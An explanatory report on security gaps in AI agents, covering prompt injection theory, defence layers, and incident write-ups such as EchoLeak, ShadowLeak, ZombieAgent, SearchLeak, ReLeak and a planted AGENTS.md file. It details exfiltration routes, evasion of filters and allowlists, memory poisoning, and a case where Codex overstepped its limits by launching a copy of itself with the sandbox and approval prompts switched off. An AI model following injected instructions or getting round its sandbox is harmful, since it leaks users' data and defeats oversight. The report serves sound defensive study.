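# Security gaps in AI agents that current defences leave open

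## How AI agents are attacked and what is meant to protect them

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading information and calling tools to carry out a task. Some agents sort mail, some browse the web and fill in forms, and coding agents edit files and run commands on a programmer's machine. To be useful, agents need access to things their users care about, so they often act with a user's own permissions and can open or send whatever the user can. They also read a lot of text written by other people, such as web pages, incoming mail and shared documents. Someone who controls text that an agent reads can sometimes control what the agent does with the user's permissions, and a large part of agent security concerns this problem.

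Companies defend agents with a mix of older security tools, designed for people and ordinary software, and newer ones designed for language models. Each tool works at a different point in the agent's operation and has access to different information, so one tool can miss an attack that another would easily catch.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by the OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), describes how the company's coding agent works. In a single pass, the user types a request, and the software around the model, called the harness, assembles a long text containing general instructions, a list of the available tools, some facts about the machine and the request itself. The harness then sends this text to the model. All the text a model receives at one step is its context. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function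 such as listing the files in a folder.

The harness, not the model, executes each tool call. It adds the output to the end of the existing text and sends all of it back to the model. The model then produces another tool call or an answer, and the cycle repeats until it answers. One request can set off hundreds of tool calls. If the user asks a follow-up question, the harness sends the earlier messages and tool results along with it, so a sentence from a web page fetched in the morning can still influence a tool call in the afternoon.

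Messages in the context carry role labels. Bolin lists four, from highest to lowest priority: system, developer, user and assistant. The label indicates how much weight the model should give the content, and the model has learned, more or less well, to respect it. The harness can also apply harder limits, such as a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses a program can reach. But in Codex the sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex supplies. Tools that a user connects through MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to tools and data) have to enforce their own guardrails. A user who knows that the agent "runs in a sandbox" could easily assume that the sandbox covers these tools too.

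### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

In a prompt injection, an outsider places instructions in content an agent reads, hoping to change what the agent does. The victim may only have asked for a summary of a web page. In jailbreaking, the attacker is the user, who tries to get a model to break its maker's rules, for example to obtain a recipe for something dangerous.

The software developer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, has defended the distinction between it and jailbreaking. Willison (2024) complained that people kept using the term to mean jailbreaking. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) argued that developers who confuse the two tend to assume the worst outcome is embarrassment for an AI company, and so leave their own products open to attack.

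The meaning of "prompt injection" hasn't settled. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, includes both "direct" injection, which comes from the user, and "indirect" injection, which comes from a web page, document or tool output. For agents, the narrower meaning, which covers only indirect injection, is more useful because the remedies differ. A company can suspend an abusive user's account, but it has no such control over a stranger who emails its staff.

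### Why a complete fix may never come

The best-known statement of the problem comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. In December 2025, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by its technical director for platforms research, David C, challenged the comparison many security professionals were making between the two attacks.

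SQL is the language programs use to give commands to databases. If a website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types, a visitor can change the command by typing a fragment of SQL in place of a name. Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer sends the database a command with a blank in it, and sends the visitor's text separately as the value for that blank. The command's structure is already fixed, so the database treats the text as a value whatever it contains. This is a good fix because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising hostile text.

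Language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data. The developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's document all reach the model as one series of tokens (words or pieces of words), from which it predicts the next. As David C puts it, "there is only ever 'next token'". He gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line telling it to approve the application. To the model, the request and the hidden line are the same kind of input. Developers can mark the CV as data, train the model to prioritise real instructions, or run a detector over the text. David C acknowledges that people are working hard on all of these methods, but argues that each tries to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) supports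 his point about labels with experiments showing that models identify who is speaking largely by how a passage sounds, even when the role label contradicts it.

David C therefore compares a language model instead to a confused deputy, which in computer security is a privileged program that an attacker tricks into using its authority for someone who lacks it. Programmers can usually fix such a program, for instance by making it check on whose behalf each request is made. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because it cannot reliably make that check, since the evidence about who is asking is itself only more text in the context.

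This argument gives good reason to think that no known change inside the model offers the guarantee a parameterised query offers, and nothing had overturned that by the following summer. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reported much the same diagnosis from Ariel Fogel, a contributor to OWASP, the non-profit group whose lists of common software weaknesses guide many developers. The argument doesn't prove that such a guarantee is impossible. David C writes that injection "may never" go away and that there is "a good chance" of this, which leaves open the possibility of a future kind of model that keeps instructions and data apart.

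Defence is still worthwhile under David C's argument, and most of his advice is about making attacks less likely and less damaging. Marking outside content as data makes an attack harder. Logging failed tool calls can expose an attacker who is still refining an approach. Lists of forbidden phrases do little, because there are endless ways to reword a sentence. He tells buyers to beware of any product whose maker claims to "stop" prompt injection. He puts most weight on safeguards in ordinary code, which limit what the system can do regardless of what the model has just read. He also likes a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. He suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

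Willison chose the name "prompt injection" because of the likeness to SQL injection. David C doesn't deny the likeness, but he objects to the expectation that prompt injection can be fixed too. Even with a fix available, SQL injection attacks peaked only around 2010, more than a decade after their discovery, when a great many unprotected websites were built around SQL databases. He fears the same will happen with prompt injection. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC was still working on formal guidance for agents as of August 2026 and was meanwhile urging organisations to rely on sandboxes, human oversight and tightly controlled access.

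### Three capabilities that are dangerous together

If the model cannot be made reliable, the next best thing is to know which agents an attacker would want to hijack. Willison's test for data theft is whether an agent has all three parts of what he called the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can then put instructions in the untrusted content that tell the agent to send the private data out. If any one of the three is missing, the theft fails.

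The outside connection is the easiest to overlook. Sending an email counts, but so does any web request, because the requested address can contain data. Loading an image makes a web request, and so does clicking a link that the agent has shown its user. Willison was particularly worried about MCP, which encourages people to combine tools from different makers. Each tool may be reasonable alone, but the combination becomes dangerous when the user connects the last one. Sometimes a single tool is enough. GitHub's own MCP server could read both public issues, which anyone can file, and private code repositories. It could also create pull requests (proposed changes to code), which could expose private material.

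Willison also noted that vendors had usually dealt with the more than a dozen reported cases since 2023 by blocking the route by which data left. This is a sensible, quick fix, but it leaves the model as open to injected instructions as before and doesn't protect users who assemble their own set of tools.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025) turned the idea into a design rule. An agent may have no more than two of three properties within a session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, or it changes things or communicates externally. An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, normally a person approving its actions. The third property is broader than Willison's. It covers a mail assistant that cannot send anything out but can still delete messages on a stranger's instruction. The trifecta does not cover this case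 because it concerns only data theft.

Fogel, in Poireault's report, called both schemes "helpful heuristics" but warned that researchers had already made attacks work with only two of the properties present. Some of the gaps are evident in the schemes' own wording. An agent with private data and untrusted input but no power to act can still give its user a false summary. Meta considers this outcome less consequential and leaves it outside the rule. Meta also counts properties per session, but Frontier Model Forum points out that injected text can remain in an agent's stored memory and resurface in later work, when the untrusted source is no longer in view.

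### A mailbox and eight defences

Suppose a bookkeeper called Priya asks a mail assistant to summarise her twelve unread messages. The assistant has tools to read, search and send mail. One message, from a stranger, includes a passage asking the assistant to find the office lunch menu and forward it to him. An attempt to steal a payroll file would work the same way.

The harness sends Priya's request and the list of tools to the model. The model produces a tool call to fetch the unread mail, and the harness adds all twelve messages to the context, so the stranger's passage now appears shortly after Priya's request. At the next step the model may write the summary, or it may produce a call to search for the menu and then another to send it. Both calls are technically valid, and Priya's account has permission to make them.

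The first defence is model training. Developers train models to rank instructions, so that text from a tool should inform the answer without directing it. The model can compare Priya's request with the stranger's passage because both are in its context, but it cannot reliably identify who wrote which. Good training helps by making the summary the more likely outcome, but an attacker can try more than once.

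A filter is a separate program or model that tries to detect and block hostile input or unsafe output. It might scan the stranger's message before the harness adds it to the context, or check the outgoing mail. Either way it has to judge by wording, and a stranger's request to forward a lunch menu can read just like a colleague's. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand recommend such filters but concede that controls on input only "partially mitigate" many common risks. Vendors often advertise that their filters catch 95% of attacks, but Willison writes that in web security 95% is "very much a failing grade". Such a score matters less than how well a filter works against attackers who adapt to it.

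Network controls, such as firewalls and lists of allowed destinations, inspect or block traffic between systems. They would help if the assistant tried to contact an unknown server from inside the company. Here it uses the company's ordinary mail service, over a connection that the firewall has to allow and that is normally encrypted. If the assistant runs in its maker's data centre, the forwarding may never pass through the company's network.

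A tool gateway is a proxy that checks the tool calls an agent sends through it. It has far more detail to check: the name of the tool, the recipient's address and the text of the message. A rule against outside recipients would stop the menu there. Without that rule, the call looks like any other email, particularly if the gateway has no copy of what Priya asked for. The gateway also can't check calls that take another route, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that tools may well operate outside the boundary an organisation monitors.

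Identity checks establish which person or agent is making a request and whether its credentials are valid. In Priya's case the credentials are valid, which is the confused deputy problem. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives an example without an attacker. An agent that processes invoices finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may both be within its limits, but nobody gave it the job of signing contracts. The agencies describe an attack in which someone compromises a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent, then uses the agent's excessive access to alter contracts and approve payments. Because these actions are carried out under a trusted identity, they look legitimate in the audit logs and are discovered late.

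An approval prompt pauses the loop so that Priya can approve or reject the agent's next action. She can judge it better than any of the software because she knows she wanted only a summary. Whether she uses that knowledge depends on what the screen shows her and how many prompts she has already clicked through that morning. OpenAI advises showing reviewers the proposed effect, the resource concerned and the destination, because they learn very little from the name of a familiar service. The Frontier Model Forum raises the possibility that some approval steps create an "illusion of oversight", and Meta says its own rule can fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

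Endpoint monitoring records which programs start on a particular laptop or server, which files they open and where they connect. If Priya uses the assistant in a browser, there is almost nothing to record. If it runs on her laptop, the monitor shows an approved program reading mail and contacting the mail server, as it does every few minutes. These records are useful mainly after an incident, when investigators can match them with the gateway's record of what the agent attempted and the harness's record of why.

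Permission limits can work even when an attack goes unnoticed. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the permissions its task needs, and summarising messages does not require a tool for sending mail. Without that tool, the assistant cannot forward the menu, however well the stranger words his passage. He might still distort the summary, or get a link into it that Priya clicks. The limits also make the assistant less useful. Next week Priya will want it to answer some of these messages, and OpenAI cautions that controls which obstruct legitimate work push people towards less governed tools. Compromises include allowing mail only to approved recipients, and designs like CaMeL, which tracks where each piece of data came from and uses code outside the model to enforce rules on how that data is used.

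| Defence | What it can observe | What it cannot observe |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | The whole context, including the request and the stranger's passage | Who really wrote each part of it |
| Filter | The wording of incoming text or proposed output | Whether the user wanted the action |
| Network control | Where traffic goes when it crosses the company's network | The purpose of traffic to an approved service; anything inside a provider's cloud |
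| Tool gateway | The tool, recipient and content of each call that passes through it | Calls by other routes; often the user's original request |
| Identity check | Which account or agent is acting, and whether its credentials are valid | Whose instructions the agent is following |
| Approval prompt | For the user, whatever the screen shows | Details missing from the screen |
| Endpoint monitoring | Programs, files and connections on one machine | Why the agent acted; work done in a provider's cloud |
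| Permission limits | Nothing; they fix in advance what the agent can reach | Misuse of permissions the task does need |

OpenAI concludes that no single layer can determine that an action is safe. It proposes combining the layers by tying each task to a token that records who started it and what it may do, then exchanging that token for narrower, short-lived credentials as the work goes on. A mail server could then refuse to send anything for a task registered as a summary. Somebody still has to define the task's limits beforehand, which is easy for a summary and much harder for "deal with my inbox". The six agencies are more cautious and tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, which would rule out most working mailboxes.

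## EchoLeak and ShadowLeak: data leaving by routes a company trusts or cannot see

By the time the six agencies gave that advice, many companies had connected an assistant to their staff's mail. In 2025 two groups of researchers showed that an outsider could steal data through such an assistant by sending its user a single email. One attack, EchoLeak, worked on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. The other, ShadowLeak, worked on Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that gathers material and writes reports. Both were demonstrations, and Microsoft and OpenAI fixed the flaws before the researchers published them. EchoLeak sent the data out through a Microsoft service that almost any Copilot customer would trust, while ShadowLeak sent it from OpenAI's servers, where customers have no security equipment.

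### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, then the research team at Aim Security, found EchoLeak. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains that when an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the company's data for relevant material and adds what it finds to the model's context. The search includes the employee's mailbox, files in OneDrive and SharePoint, and Teams chats. Outsiders can't log in to Copilot, but they can add to the material it searches by emailing someone who can.

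The attack began with such an email, which could come from any address. The victim didn't have to open it. When the victim later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material, and the model followed the email's instructions. It picked out something sensitive from its context and wrote an answer containing an image, with the stolen text in the image's web address. The victim's browser then requested the image to display it, and the request carried the text away. Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim only has to use the product normally. The attack depended on Copilot retrieving the attacker's email, so Ravia's team wrote theirs to match a wide range of workplace questions.

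Microsoft had put several obstacles in the way. A filter screened incoming text for prompt injection, but it missed the email, which read like advice to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI. Copilot also removed links to outside websites from its answers, but it recognised only some of the ways to write a link. Copilot normally lists the sources behind an answer, which might have led a user to the email. The team got Copilot to omit the email from the list.

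The last obstacle was Copilot's content security policy, a set of rules that can limit the domains from which a browser loads a page's images. Copilot's list had about thirty entries, nearly all of them Microsoft services, so the browser would have blocked an image loaded directly from an attacker's server. But some web services will fetch another address on request, for example to embed its content in a page, and Ravia's team searched the allowed domains for one that did. They first found one in SharePoint, which worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, and then one in Teams that needed no action by the victim. The browser requested an image from Teams, as the policy permitted, and Teams forwarded the request to the attacker's server.

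The browser enforced the list correctly, since it contacted only approved domains. A domain name shows who runs a server, but not where that server will send a request next. A company's firewall or web gateway would have had the same problem. An office that runs on Microsoft 365 contacts Teams all day and can't simply block it. A gateway that decrypts traffic might have noticed an unfamiliar web address inside an image request. It could not have seen Microsoft's servers then contact the attacker's, because that traffic never entered the customer's network.

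Aim gave two different answers on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to the team's knowledge, "no admin configuration or user behavior could have prevented the exploitation". Aim Security's *EchoLeak* attributes the exposure to Copilot's default configuration and mentions labels that restrict the use of sensitive documents and a setting that makes Copilot ignore external email. That setting should have stopped this attack, because the hostile email would never have reached the model, but it would also have prevented Copilot from helping staff with mail from customers or suppliers. Anyone who used Copilot with Microsoft's default settings was exposed.

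Aim Labs contacted Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finalised the patch in May, and the researchers published their findings on June 11, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw is CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10 in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers didn't need to do anything. Reddy and Gujral's later case study, *EchoLeak*, calls it a "real-world" exploit in its title, and the product was in wide use, but the only known attackers were Aim Labs' researchers.

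Ravia classed EchoLeak as an "LLM scope violation", a broader kind of flaw in which text from an untrusted source leads the model to use trusted data that the text's author has no right to see. He wanted a specific name because programmers had been able to build a defence against stack overflows once they separated them from other memory errors. Aim was also selling a guardrail based on the idea. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of a leak already seen in a dozen products. He is right about the basic pattern, which is the lethal trifecta again. The new element in Ravia's account is that the attack worked in a major office product without the victim clicking anything or pointing the assistant at a hostile document.

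### ShadowLeak

EchoLeak needed the victim's browser to load an image. Three months after its publication, the network security company Radware described an attack on Deep Research in which the theft did not involve the victim's computer. Deep Research reads websites and documents for five to thirty minutes before it delivers a report, and users can connect it to sources such as Gmail, Google Drive, Outlook, Teams and GitHub. In Radware's *ShadowLeak* demonstration, the victim had connected Gmail, allowed web search and asked for research on that day's mail about a new-employee process.

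The mailbox contained a message from the attacker and a genuine one from a personnel department that gave an employee's name and address. The attacker's instructions could be in white text on a white background, which the recipient wouldn't notice but the agent would read. Deep Research read both messages, then put the employee's details into a web address on the attacker's server and opened it. It did not ask the user to confirm this, and nothing about it appeared on the screen.

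OpenAI's training gave the model some resistance to the attack. The first versions of the email failed because the model recognised the request as malicious. In later attempts, the agent treated the attacker's web address as suspicious and searched for it online instead of opening it. Radware's researchers kept revising the email, using the parts of the model's reasoning that ChatGPT displayed as clues to why each attempt had failed. In the version that worked, the model first converted the personal details into a coded form, so the software that made the web request received a meaningless-looking string, with no visible name or address for a check to catch.

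Radware reports that this version succeeded every time in repeated tests. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces most of an email that Radware had published and reports a 50% success rate with the same user request. Neither company says how many times it ran the test. Radware had used several variants and sent OpenAI a more reliable one a day after its first report, so the two figures may be for different emails. Even a 50% success rate would be enough for an attacker, who can send another email if the first one fails.

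ShadowLeak leaves a larger blind spot than EchoLeak. OpenAI already limited the domains from which ChatGPT could load images shown in a user's browser, but Radware found no comparable limit on the addresses that Deep Research could open from OpenAI's servers, so the attacker didn't need a trusted service to relay the data. The customer's defences were also in the wrong place, because the mail went from Google's servers to OpenAI's, and the stolen details went from OpenAI's servers to the attacker's. The employee's laptop only sent a request to ChatGPT and received a report, so a firewall or web gateway in the office would have recorded normal use of ChatGPT. Data-loss tools, which search outgoing traffic for things like customer records, had nothing to search, and endpoint monitoring had no unusual program or file to record.

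Radware recommends that companies strip hidden text from email before an agent reads it, but considers this much less effective than continuously checking whether the agent's actions still match the user's goal. Such a check might well have caught Deep Research sending an employee's address to an unknown website. But a customer needs a record of the agent's actions to run the check, and Deep Research was working inside OpenAI's service. Radware also had a commercial reason to recommend this kind of check, because it was preparing a product to do it. A company acting alone could take the blunter step of forbidding staff to connect their mailboxes to Deep Research.

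Radware reported the flaw on June 18, 2025, through Bugcrowd, a company that handles vulnerability reports for others. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers, and marked it as resolved on September 3. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft* dates the public disclosure to September 18. Radware describes a proof of concept and mentions no real victims, but victims would have had no way to notice. Only OpenAI's records could have shown whether anyone else had exploited the flaw.

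### A fix for one route, then a broader one

To prevent leaks like ShadowLeak, OpenAI first stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses. The agent could open an address exactly as it had received it, but could no longer add a stolen name to the end. *ZombieAgent* describes how Radware got around this rule by supplying a set of ready-made addresses, so that the data was conveyed by which ones the agent opened and in what order. Every request complied with the rule, because it applied to each address separately and not to the sequence.

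The same research showed that an attack could outlast the conversation in which it began. ChatGPT has a memory feature that stores facts about the user for later chats. OpenAI had tried to separate memory from connected services by blocking the use of memory in any chat that had already used a connection, but ChatGPT could still use memory first and a connection afterwards. If a user shared a file containing hostile instructions, those instructions could be saved to memory and cause a leak in later chats. This is the stored-memory problem that the Frontier Model Forum describes. Radware also altered a medical history held in memory, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice without any data leaving.

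Radware reported these flaws on September 26, 2025, and Bugcrowd reproduced the attack within four days. OpenAI released a fix on December 16, almost twelve weeks after the report, and Radware (2026) disclosed the flaws publicly on January 8.

Later that month OpenAI described a more general defence in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), which gives two reasons for not relying on a list of trusted websites. Many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link can start on an approved domain and end at an attacker's. A strict list would also warn users about harmless sites so often that they would learn to click through the warnings.

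OpenAI's alternative checks the whole address, not just the domain. A separate program with no access to anyone's conversations or accounts explores the public web, much as a search engine does, and records the addresses it finds. When an agent is about to load an address automatically, ChatGPT checks whether that exact address is in the record. If it is, the agent may load it; otherwise, ChatGPT either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

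The reasoning is sound because an already public address that a crawler found without seeing any private data is very unlikely to contain one user's payroll details. The check also doesn't depend on recognising a hostile email, which matters because OpenAI concedes in its March 2026 article that programs that screen incoming text don't usually catch fully developed attacks. By then, the protection, which OpenAI calls Safe Url, covered searches and page visits in Deep Research, the product that ShadowLeak had exploited.

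OpenAI claims only that the check prevents an agent from quietly leaking a user's data "through the URL itself". A hostile page can still mislead the model, and a user who sees the warning can still approve the link. An agent can also leak data by writing to a connected service instead of loading a page. OpenAI had moved from blocking one trick to restricting a whole category of web requests. This was an improvement, but injected instructions could still reach the model.

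### More leaks from Copilot in 2026

Microsoft 365 Copilot went through a similar series of repairs and new discoveries. In June 2026 the data security company Varonis published *SearchLeak*, which describes an attack on Copilot's enterprise search feature. The victim only had to click one link. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so tools that look for suspicious links were unlikely to flag it, and it contained text that Copilot treated as instructions rather than a search query. Copilot then searched the victim's mail and put what it found into the address of an image.

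Microsoft had a safeguard that turned risky parts of an answer into harmless plain text, but it ran only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it requested the image before the safeguard took effect. The content security policy limited where images could come from, but as in EchoLeak, an allowed service passed the request on. This time the service was Bing, which fetches images from user-supplied addresses to search for similar ones. Bing was already on the list of allowed domains that Ravia had published a year earlier. Whatever Microsoft did about the Teams service after EchoLeak, it left another allowed domain that could pass requests on.

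Varonis concludes that any allowed domain on such a list is a possible way out for data if it fetches addresses supplied by users. A company that builds its own assistant can check its list for these services, but Copilot's customers can't because Microsoft controls the list. The Hacker News (2026) points out that customers could neither patch nor reconfigure the parts that failed. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so every customer got the repair without installing anything. Varonis had shown a proof of concept, not an attack on real victims. Microsoft labelled the flaw critical but scored it 6.5 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5.

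Another Varonis finding, CoSnitch, followed in August. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*, it combined malicious links with instructions planted in Copilot's persistent memory, and Microsoft again fixed the flaw on its servers.

The Aim researchers behind EchoLeak had since become Cato AI Labs, part of the network company Cato Networks. On December 3, 2026, they presented three new zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). Like EchoLeak, each attack began with an email that the victim never had to open. The data could leave by three routes: the address of an image, a link to a saved file, and code (AIAIAI.FYI, *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2026). A sandbox documented as blocking outgoing traffic failed to do so. The image route again passed through Bing (Nexo Causal, *ReLeak*,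 2026).

Microsoft patched the three flaws on September 17, November 11 and November 15, before the disclosure, and Cato knew of no real attacks. The flaws show that the EchoLeak fix closed the route Aim had reported but left the wider class open. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Cato's researchers, who similarly said that "too little progress has been made." Cato sells AI security products and gains from that view, but three working attacks on a product after eighteen months of scrutiny are good evidence for it.

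### What customers can now control

Since February 2026, OpenAI has offered organisations a stricter ChatGPT setting for people who handle sensitive data, described in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). It began extending Lockdown Mode to personal accounts in June. The setting limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, so the agent makes no live request that could carry data to an attacker. It also turns off agent mode and Deep Research, the feature that ShadowLeak exploited. This would have prevented ShadowLeak, but users lose Deep Research.

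Willison (2026) approved of these limits because they don't depend on the model's judgement. Lockdown Mode removes the outside connection from the lethal trifecta by means that a cleverly worded email can't influence. Willison also inferred that ChatGPT, in its default settings, lacks robust protection against a determined data thief. OpenAI comes close to agreeing when it says in its announcement that some network features carry risks the industry's safeguards haven't fully addressed, and it labels those features "Elevated Risk".

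OpenAI's Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable every connected app in workspaces managed by a company, according to the setting's help page, *Lockdown Mode*. Administrators decide which apps members may use and which actions the agent may take in each. OpenAI advises them to consider who could see the result of an action. Reading from a trusted app is less likely to leak data directly, although it can supply the sensitive data that an attacker wants to send by another route. Writing to an app is riskier, particularly if an outsider might see what the agent wrote. A company that switches on Lockdown Mode but allows broad write access may therefore still leave attackers a way to extract data. OpenAI says that the mode doesn't guarantee protection against data theft.

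Audit logs restore some of the visibility customers lose when an agent runs on someone else's servers. OpenAI's compliance platform lets administrators at eligible organisations review which apps people used, what data they shared and which sources they connected. An investigator could use these records to work out what an agent had read. The records do not block anything, and OpenAI describes them mainly as records of app activity. ShadowLeak sent data out through the agent's built-in browser, so a company that relies on the logs should check whether they include the web addresses an agent opens.

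Copilot customers have fewer options. The Hacker News suggests letting Copilot index less material, which limits what any future leak can reach. It also recommends watching for strange Copilot search links and unusual requests to Bing's image service. Customers have a chance of spotting those requests because an employee's browser makes them from inside the company's network, but they would have had no such chance with ShadowLeak.

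Lockdown Mode has a further limit that matters to software companies. It does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

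## Instruction files planted in the Downloads folder

Coding agents such as Codex often run on a programmer's own computer, where a hijacked agent can install software and change settings as well as leak data. Many software projects include an instruction file that tells coding agents, for example, how to run the tests. Codex and several other agents look for AGENTS.md, while Anthropic's Claude Code looks first for CLAUDE.md. An agent loads the file when it starts work in a folder and follows it much as it would follow the user's instructions. In October 2026, Forever Security reported finding an instruction file that its customer had apparently never written or asked for.

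### The file on a customer's computer

Forever Security sells software that monitors AI agents. *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on October 22 by the company's researchers Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, begins with an alert from a customer's machine. A coding agent had tried mid-session to install the package function-color from npm, a public library of ready-made JavaScript code. Other security companies had already identified the package as malicious, and Forever's software blocked it before any of its code ran. npm has since removed it.

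Blocking a package with a bad record is routine, but Weizman and Samet looked further because the instruction to install this one, function-color, came from an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder. The 13-kilobyte file was aimed at Codex and read like dull engineering guidelines, with the install request near the end.

Nobody knew how the file had got there. Weizman and Samet point out that a web page can save a file to a visitor's Downloads folder without a click, under any name and with any contents, and they built a page that did this. Marc David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, notes that this was a demonstration and that nobody knows whether an attacker used the same route against the customer. The subtitle of Forever's article says attackers drop these files "from the Web", which goes further than the evidence. The firm found one file, and a program already on the machine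 could have written it.

It is also unclear what the package would have done to this customer. According to David, the campaign behind function-color delivers malware to Windows computers, but the planted file relied on a program that is part of macOS.

The web route is plausible, though a person at the screen might notice a strange download. David reports that in tests by the news site BleepingComputer, Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking but showed a download notification, while Brave asked for approval first. But there may be nobody watching when an agent opens a real browser, which Forever reports happens in about a quarter of the agent sessions it monitors.

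An attacker would still need someone to start an agent in the Downloads folder. Weizman told BleepingComputer that people do this to tidy the folder or to work on something they have just downloaded. Forever's telemetry suggests the habit is common, with about half of its customers running a coding agent there. VPNLab.io's *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* adds that Claude Code alone had started more than 1,300 sessions from that folder on customers' machines. Neither figure shows what share of all sessions start there, and if a customer is a whole company, one employee running an agent there is enough for the company to be counted in that half. Forever is also inconsistent about the first figure, because its summary for security managers describes the half as companies where employees use these assistants at all.

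### The tests on Codex and Claude Code

Weizman and Samet next tested the attacker's file, unchanged, on Codex in an isolated virtual machine. According to *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026), someone had only to open Codex in the folder and give it any task. Codex ran the attacker's program in more than 90% of attempts. For most attempts, the researchers replaced the malware with a harmless program that opened a calculator, and they ran the real package once.

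Following the file's instructions, Codex first added an MCP server to its own settings, with a start-up command that installed the package. Those settings apply to the whole computer, so every later Codex session would run the command, whichever project the user opened.

Codex's sandbox blocked the network access that the installation needed. Codex then started a second copy of itself with the sandbox and the approval prompts switched off. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) quotes Forever as saying that the model wrote this setting itself, while David reports that the file's instructions called for it. Either way, a sandbox offers little protection if the agent inside it can start another copy outside.

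Training also gave the model some resistance. Markovic reports that the model refuses a short request to install a package, and that the document's length and mundane tone helped it get past this resistance. This fits the finding of Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell that models identify who is speaking largely by how a passage sounds, since a long page of engineering guidelines sounds like something an employer would write.

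The researchers wrote their own instruction file for Claude Code, a CLAUDE.md, which nobody has found on a customer's machine. It told the agent to edit a setting, supposedly to use the employer's gateway, but the edit sent the agent's requests to the researchers' server instead of Anthropic's. Each request carries the user's login token. The researchers tried a captured token on Anthropic's real service, which treated them as the user, so they had taken over an account without malware. Their server could also answer in place of Anthropic's model and send the agent tool calls.

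Claude Code made the settings change in about half of the tests. KIberblick gives a lower figure, about a fifth, for attempts that also ran the researchers' code within the same session. (VPNLab.io attaches the 50% to running code, but KIberblick and Markovic both attach it to the settings change.)

These results don't fairly compare the two products, because an attacker wrote the Codex file, researchers wrote the Claude Code one, and the two percentages count different outcomes. Weizman and Samet did find Claude much harder to fool. Claude Code normally asks a person to approve this kind of change, and it often refuses changes that look wrong. KIberblick credits the approval request with stopping half of the attempts, though the model's own refusals presumably stopped some of those.

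### Why the usual controls did not react

If the file came from a web page, a firewall or web gateway would have recorded a browser downloading a small text file, which is routine, and a scan would have found no program code in it. The operating system blocks a program downloaded from the internet until the user approves it, but Markovic notes that this protection doesn't apply to plain text. The agent then read the file and followed its instructions, as its makers had designed it to do.

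Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder. However, Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there, and that trust covers files that arrive later. This is reasonable for a project folder, which changes mainly when the programmer or a colleague changes it, but much less so for a folder that any website can add to.

Claude Code's rules for finding instruction files increase the risk. According to KIberblick, since September 2026 it has also read AGENTS.md files where there is no CLAUDE.md, and it looks in every folder above the one where it starts. If a programmer unpacks a project inside Downloads and starts the agent in the project's folder, the agent could still load a hostile file from Downloads.

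The attack on Forever's customer failed because function-color had a reputation. A new package would not have had one, and the Claude Code test involved no package. A list of allowed destinations might have caught the attack in that test, because the agent's requests went to an unfamiliar server. But few companies could keep such a list strict, because programmers fetch code and documentation from so many places.

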